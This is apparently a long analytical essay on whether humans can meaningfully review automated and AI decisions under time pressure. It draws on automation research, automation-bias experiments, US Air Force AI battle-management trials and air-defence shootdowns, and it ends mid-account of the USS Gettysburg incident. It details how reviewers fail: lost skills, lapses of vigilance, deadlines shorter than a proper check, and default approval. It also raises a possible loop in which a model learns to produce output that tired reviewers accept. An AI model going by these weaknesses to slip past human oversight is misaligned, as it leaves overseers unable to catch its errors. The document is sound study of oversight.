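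Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of watching, a former expert may perform like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves when they rarely use that knowledge. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned their skills by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

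Reviewers who lose skill mainly lose information, because they can no longer tell what the data on the screen mean, or need longer to work it out. Exercises without the system would show this directly. The share of reviewers who have ever done the underlying job is a less direct indication, but easier to collect.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

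Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a human operator. An organisation installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the organisation automated the task because human judgment was inadequate, operators have little reason to trust their own judgment when they disagree with the computer.

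That conclusion is too strong for some cases. A person can sometimes check an answer without redoing the work, as when a flight list shows that a suspicious radar track is a scheduled airliner. The argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same data as the computer and no such shortcut. It also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

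### Endsley and the out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and other researchers tested parts of this argument in experiments. They call a person "out of the loop" when automation does so much of the work that the person no longer knows what is happening and struggles to intervene. The phrase describes a state of mind, so it can apply to someone who is formally in the loop and approves every action.

Endsley traces the problem to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and a loss of engagement. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules to recommend decisions. When the software failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. The amount of awareness operators lost depended on how much control they had kept.

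Someone who has lost situation awareness needs more time to regain it than a fifteen-second decision window allows. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that adding automation, or making it more reliable, makes operators less likely to notice critical information and take over when they must. Improving the software can therefore weaken the human safeguard, though the change may still be worthwhile. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and its reviewers miss 50 of them. A better version makes ten mistakes in the same number of decisions, and its less attentive reviewers miss nine. Far fewer mistakes get through, but the reviewers now catch only one in ten, and the organisation should not rely on them to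 catch more.

Operators' own ratings of their awareness are unreliable. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's measured awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. It is better to ask operators factual questions, such as whether a particular valve is open now.

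Authority over an automated system is of little use to people who don't know how to override it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, investigators attributed both crashes to a system that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off when it activated in error.

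### Silence as consent and the price of refusing

Some arrangements undermine even an alert and well-informed reviewer. If a system proceeds unless somebody objects, a reviewer who is still reading, has left the desk or cannot decide has in effect approved. If the reviewer has 30 seconds to object but a proper check takes 40, the reviewer loses the authority to refuse before knowing whether to use it.

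The share of actions that went ahead without any recorded human input roughly measures how much an organisation relies on silence as approval. An auditor should also find out what reviewers can do besides approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving them the power to stop an agent, revoke its access or roll back its actions, because otherwise they may be able to approve but not intervene.

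Organisational pressure can take away a reviewer's authority to refuse in practice, even when the rules still grant it. An approval may take one click, while a refusal requires a written explanation and a call to a superior. If managers judge reviewers by the number of cases they complete, each refusal lowers a reviewer's score. Reviewers may also expect to be blamed if an attack succeeds because they hesitated. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an output should oversee it, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

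A low refusal rate is weak evidence of pressure to approve, because the system might simply be accurate. The evidence is stronger if refusals drop just after managers introduce a new target, or if people who refused lost promotions or assignments. Pressure can also work without a written rule. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

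### How the failures combine as a crisis grows

In a crisis, reviewers face more cases and less familiar ones, while delay becomes more harmful. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) describes this pattern in simulated and real control-room incidents. As a fault spreads, operators have more to monitor, more explanations to consider and more colleagues to inform. Software can add to the burden through "clumsy automation", which saves effort in quiet periods but demands it in busy ones. For example, some expert systems explained a diagnosis only after reaching it, when operators were already dealing with the consequences of the fault.

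Suppose an operator in calm conditions gets one alert every two minutes and needs 30 seconds to check it, so checking takes a quarter of the operator's time. In a crisis, two alerts arrive each minute, and each needs a full minute because it is unfamiliar. Two minutes of work now arrive every minute. To keep pace, the operator can spend only 30 seconds on each alert, half of what it needs. An auditor who looked only at the average review time would see no change, because it was 30 seconds before the crisis too.

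The other failures make this shortage of time worse. With 30 seconds, the operator is likely to start from the recommendation and check it against the data on the same screen, since calling another unit takes too long. An operator who has only been monitoring must first work out what is happening. In unfamiliar cases, the software is most likely to be wrong and a lack of practice matters most. As delay becomes more harmful, commanders also have a reason to let actions proceed by default, and anyone who refuses approval has to justify holding up the response.

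After the crisis, the approvals may look like evidence that the system worked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count them as successes when training the next version, that version may learn to produce output that tired people accept easily. They describe this feedback loop as possible but do not claim to have observed it.

It's less certain that overloaded people will side with the machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 comment about operators who let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Woods and Patterson also report that busy operators ignored some expert systems. An overloaded reviewer may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

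People can sometimes cope with escalating demands. A few minutes into a space shuttle launch, controllers noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid. They quickly calculated that the leak was below the preset limit for aborting the ascent, so the mission continued. They then changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, to learn more about the leak, and brought in engineers to help plan the rest of the flight. The controllers had a clear threshold for the urgent decision, a shared voice system that kept colleagues informed, and more people to call on for the decisions that could wait.

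### Whether the fault lies in review or in its design

Defenders of human approval can reply that most of these failures come from choices about software, staffing and rules. An organisation could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view, give the reviewer a second source of data, treat silence as refusal, or stop scoring reviewers by how many decisions they handle.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing work between pilots and a computer. When the computer located and identified the target but pilots controlled weapon release, they responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This suggests that keeping a real task helps people stay alert, but it does not show that the pilots would have caught a wrongly identified target. *Level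 of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

Researchers also disagree about how general the out-of-the-loop problem is. A meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improved performance in routine conditions but worsened it when the automation failed, a pattern called the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this trade-off with expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. By their measure, situation awareness improved with more automation.

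Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment tested a valve fault, while the software supporting the operators kept working. This objection is strong because a reviewer's job is to catch the software's own errors. They also noted that the study had few crews and that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. But their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they accept that the effect's strength in such settings remains an open question.

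The argument that better design can solve this problem is weakest when the deadline is fixed and short, because many of the design changes take time. Recording a view before seeing the recommendation takes longer than reading the recommendation, and so does consulting a second source. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

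Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and thought they could shut down a failing process by hand if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

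## Can people catch a machine's mistakes in seconds? Experimental evidence

Experimenters choose which of a machine's recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many wrong ones people accept and how many correct ones they reject. Auditors who look at past approvals often can't do this because they don't know which recommendations were wrong. Several teams have run such experiments with short time limits, though most of their participants were students or online volunteers, not working operators.

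### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features obscured. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

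The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, they were young and had attended university.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

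All four percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. In a second analysis, Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The adjusted rates of following wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, roughly double the earlier rates because about half of the advice was wrong.

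The 8.3% figure understates the chance that a cadet with the right answer would give it up, because it also counts trials in which the cadet was already wrong. With only two possible answers, those cadets agreed with the AI's wrong advice and had no reason to switch. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than chance. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed the minds of about 11% of the cadets who had been right and 35% of the civilians who had been right. Cadets would have started with the same wrong answer as the AI in another 23% of the trials with wrong advice. Adding this to the 8.3% gives a rough estimate that cadets' final answers were wrong in about 31% of those trials, which is much less reassuring than the 3.9% figure.

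The 44% figure for rejecting correct advice is probably too high. The 516 trials nearly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. At 77% accuracy, such cases would make up about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections. The paper concludes that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but these counts don't support that.

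Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets resisted wrong advice better because of military training and education about AI, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, more of them were men, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Fewer than half of those invited took part. In the paper's regression, knowing more about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference.

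Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a well-tested adviser more would usually be sensible. But in this experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who relies on a supplier's assurances could make the same mistake.

The experiment was also a mild test of how reviewers perform under pressure. The time limit applied to the first answer, and the paper mentions none for considering the advice. Cadets saw one aircraft at a time, with no combat stress and no queue. Because they always judged an aircraft already in front of them, the experiment could not show whether they would notice a threat the system had missed. Advice that is wrong half the time also gives people good reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review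 that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate.

### What the nine-country survey adds

The civilians came from a larger survey experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft test to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of several countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. If few people abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of all disagreements.

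Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They combined participants' knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into an index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those at the top.

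The curve fits the theory, but the switching rate combines people who corrected an error with people who gave up a right answer. The 16% rate at the top could therefore reflect good judgment or stubbornness. Few participants were near the top, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

People relied more on advice when they were unsure. They switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

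Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could reasonably stand in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft, because they saw no reason for the two groups to differ on such a task. The West Point results weaken that argument. They also make it risky to use either group to predict how an experienced air-defence crew would behave.

### Reversing a decision to kill

People deferred to the machine even more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played a drone operator who had to tell enemies from civilians. They saw eight images in quick succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they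 were, heard a robot's opinion, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random, disagreeing with participants half the time whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of disagreements. Their accuracy fell from about 72% initially to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from about 65% to 41.3%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates.

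In the second experiment, people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, only slightly less often than when a talking humanoid robot disagreed.

Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but the symbol had disappeared, so they could rely only on memory. Those who changed their minds had initially rated their confidence at around 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable when you are close to guessing, and participants got no feedback to show them that this one was useless. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have no independent information than about reviewers who are short of time.

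Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Participants showed some caution, reversing fewer identifications when they had first seen a civilian than when they had first seen an enemy. But the robot still persuaded many of them to fire at a target they had first identified as civilian.

People seem more sceptical when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But these were written explanations, and advice can change people's answers even when they believe they are judging for themselves. A target-identification screen also doesn't present its output as a moral opinion, even when an error will kill someone.

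### What changes when people have less time

To isolate the effect of speed, an experiment has to give people the same task with different time limits. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) did this in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, with 129 online volunteers and 78 pairs of faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether the photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The experimenters made the system wrong on six pairs and told participants its true accuracy, 92.3%.

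The advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Final accuracy was 77.6% after 2 seconds, 79.3% after 5 and 79.8% after 10. But participants would have scored 92.3% if they had copied the system every time, because it made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs. Participants using it made between five and six on average.

They also missed many of the system's mistakes. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 31% at 10, relative to their first answers. The drop was smallest at 10 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two system errors at each time limit, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from more time.

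Confidence mattered here as well. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% of those where they had felt certain. The faces had disappeared by the time participants saw the system's answer, so they could not check it against them. An officer at a passport desk can look again and might do better.

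Whether people get a machine's advice before or after they look for themselves may matter as much as how long they have. In Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of higher or lower reliability. When the advice came before the search, people did worse with the shorter limit, with or without the aid. When it came after the search, only those working alone did worse with the shorter limit. In both cases, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

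*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later paper by the same authors, studied a simulated medical search. People searched less of the image when they were short of time, and also when they had an automated aid. The aid prevented much of the harm from time pressure but, as before, people using it did worse than the aid alone.

People do not always depend more on a machine when they have less time. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* tested an aid that was 85% reliable and found no sign of greater dependence under time pressure. The task was fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to rely on it. According to the paper, earlier experiments in which a highly reliable aid had offset the effects of time pressure used much tighter time limits.

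### Why checking can make an accurate machine worse

Why do people so often drag down a good system? Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that a reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer also rejects. In a two-way choice where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review improves the result only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f, or h/f > (1 − e)/e

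If a system is right 92.3% of the time, reviewers must be about 12 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one to break even. Reviewers who reject 5% of the correct recommendations would therefore have to catch 60% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, reviewers who reject 5% of the correct recommendations would fall short even if they caught every mistake.

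In the West Point experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, so anyone who was right more than half the time could improve on it. A low rate of following bad advice in that experiment therefore does not show that cadets would improve an accurate system.

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad, however. If approving a wrong recommendation does K times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the required ratio is divided by K. With K = 12, a reviewer of the 92.3% system only has to reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones. Overall accuracy, the main measure in most of these experiments, can therefore make review look useless when it would prevent the worst outcomes.

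The pattern extends well beyond faces and luggage. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

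That weakens the argument that a system needs human approval because it is fast and accurate. A reviewer could still be useful, despite the average result, if they have information the system lacks.

### The Air Force's battle-management trials

The US Air Force has tested AI advice on working military staff in a series of short trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the trials, companies build planning software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Almost all the published results come from the armed forces themselves.

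According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, probably of the first trial in April 2025, the AI doubled the number of problems people could address and produced three times as many solutions, with no loss of quality.

In the second trial, that July, the software matched weapons to targets. It made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. The department adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 90%, 600 of 6,000 recommendations would still be invalid.

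Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. For example, Claude described a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. People with the right expertise did notice some mistakes, but the published accounts don't give the number they missed.

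In the third trial, in September 2025, people and AI tools produced whole courses of action, such as plans for an airstrike or for protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, that the AI took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Henley does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which came from software.

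The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing so its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

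The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best. Still, the gap between 97% and 48% is large, and these caveats give no reason to think people would have matched the software's speed.

For human control, the more serious problem is that the trial compared how well people and software write plans but did not measure how well people review them. An officer who produces a valid plan only half the time on an unfamiliar problem may struggle to recognise an invalid one. The infrared example suggests that judging a plan can be easier than writing one, but the trial's published figures don't show how much easier.

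The figures also leave out the time a commander would need to check a plan, which could use up much of the 18 minutes saved. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. That trust was justified only if she could find what was wrong or missing under a deadline.

The trials continued in May 2026, when the Air Force combined several planning steps in one exercise. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six with the software. Participants examined the tools' reasoning and reported weaknesses to the developers, and the number and quality of plans rose in the second week. The software and its users were both improving, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

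A further trial in July compared runs with and without the companies' tools. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes favourable observations from researchers but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

None of these published accounts describes planting wrong recommendations to see whether operators would catch them. So although the trials are good evidence that software can produce military plans quickly, they are weak evidence that people can supervise it at that pace.

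### The experiment that is missing

A trained crew in a real crisis might catch more mistakes than the laboratory volunteers did, because it may know the local air traffic, recognise a familiar fault or ask another unit for help, none of which the volunteers could do. It might also catch fewer, because the volunteers were not afraid or exhausted, had no queue of decisions and faced no consequences for mistakes. Nobody can calculate an air-defence crew's catch rate from these differences. The evidence still justifies concern about a common arrangement in which an unsure reviewer checks an accurate system without any better information.

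A more useful experiment would put qualified operators at realistic consoles for full shifts. The system would be right about 95% of the time, and the experimenters would plant the remaining errors. Some would be visible in the operator's own data, and others only in a second source. A few real threats would produce no alert, because the West Point design did not test missed warnings.

The experimenters would then vary the decision window and, separately, whether recommendations arrive singly or in bursts. The window might be ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes, and would cover the review as well as the first look. The experimenters would also test the software without reviewers and the operators without software, to see whether combining the two helped.

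Such a test would need to be large, because accurate systems make few errors. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35% when the window shortens. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), they need about 170 planted errors in each condition. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, each condition requires about 3,400 recommendations, or 17 operators reviewing 200 each. Testing three windows and two arrival patterns would make six conditions and require about 100 operators. The number needed would probably be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

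Most university laboratories couldn't do this, but it is feasible for an air force that already brings battle managers, software developers and human-performance researchers together several times a year. The air force could start by altering a few of the software's recommendations in the next trial. The operators would have to agree beforehand that they might be deceived, without knowing when, because people who expect a planted error will look harder than they would on an ordinary shift.

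## Air defence: cases in which operators had seconds to decide

Air-defence crews have worked to short deadlines for decades, and they have faced fear, noise and consequences that laboratory volunteers never did. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can sometimes check people's memories against equipment recordings. The evidence is very detailed for USS Vincennes in 1988, good for two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, partly redacted for USS Gettysburg in 2024, and thin for three American jets lost over Kuwait in 2026.

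### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing about 290 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and displayed its height, speed and transponder code, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report does not support some accounts that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Aegis could automatically label very fast, high-flying aircraft "assumed enemy", but the airliner was far too slow and low to trigger that rule. The crew chose the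 labels themselves, first marking the flight "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for flights from Iran, and about three minutes later relabelling it an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew.

The F-14 label came from a stray signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner always answered in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a brief reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor had left the query pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

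A second mistake came in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when the crew member who coordinated information about aircraft began repeatedly reporting that this one was descending. The ship's tapes show it climbing steadily, and the coordinator's own console would have shown the same. The captain's main air-defence adviser also had a console but didn't check it, and later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

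The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Rogers's superiors had agreed that he could fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The crew broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply, though they addressed some of them to an "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer those. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

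The frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Some of the crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight and said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged it no threat, partly because of its course and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Sides had an easier decision, since the aircraft was not flying towards it. But the crew members who suspected an airliner show that people could interpret the data correctly in the time available.

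Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistakes on Vincennes caused the shootdown. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it was unidentified and heading for the ship during a battle. A climbing aircraft could still attack, and an attacker could use a civilian transponder code. If Crowe was right, requiring a captain's approval gave the passengers little protection, because nothing the captain could learn in time would have shown that the aircraft was harmless.

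Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark in May 1987, and rules revised after the attack allowed commanders to respond before being shot at.

The American armed forces investigated themselves and found no culpable conduct by their personnel. Their findings about the data are more credible, because they contradict what the crew remembered. Several crew members recalled the airliner at about 7,800 feet around the time of the engagement. It was then at about 13,000 feet, and fell back to 7,800 only after the missiles hit it. Crowe first said publicly that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes are incomplete, however, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had called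 up on their displays.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to respond. Following the rules of engagement, they sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

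The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a jet descending to land fitted the criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was isolated, not that the weapon fired by itself.

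This crew had the authority to refuse, but the information that might have corrected the computer was somewhere else. Waiting would probably have worked, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the symbol had been right, the missile could have killed them while they waited. The army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

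The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how an attempt to add human control contributed to its loss. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the two shootdowns. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the order caused the system to fire. The Patriot missile, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18, killing the pilot.

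An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and its criticism does seem misplaced. There was an approval step, but the officer either did not know or did not remember that an order to get ready was also an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, the army had set Patriot up to run largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, with operators who trusted the software, but it was working among thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended more operator control and changes to software, displays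 and training.

Hawley traces the problem to the 1970s. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any incoming object would have been a target. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among aircraft that are easy to confuse with threats. When it entered service in 1984, the army advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the army came away overconfident. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but the army still later reduced its crews' training and experience.

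Hawley thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Official policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice a person sitting at the console could satisfy it. Training rewarded performing drills correctly more than thinking critically, so operators had little practice in spotting a false classification. A general asked how to keep people alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks nobody can realistically be expected to do this.

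After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Against a ballistic missile, that permission could easily arrive too late. Hawley says the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because no more missiles came.

Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary in an attack by many missiles at once, because operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to have learned from difficult practice cases when to trust the software and when to question it. The army added some training of this kind after 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations the operators had not seen before.

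### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile exploded. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

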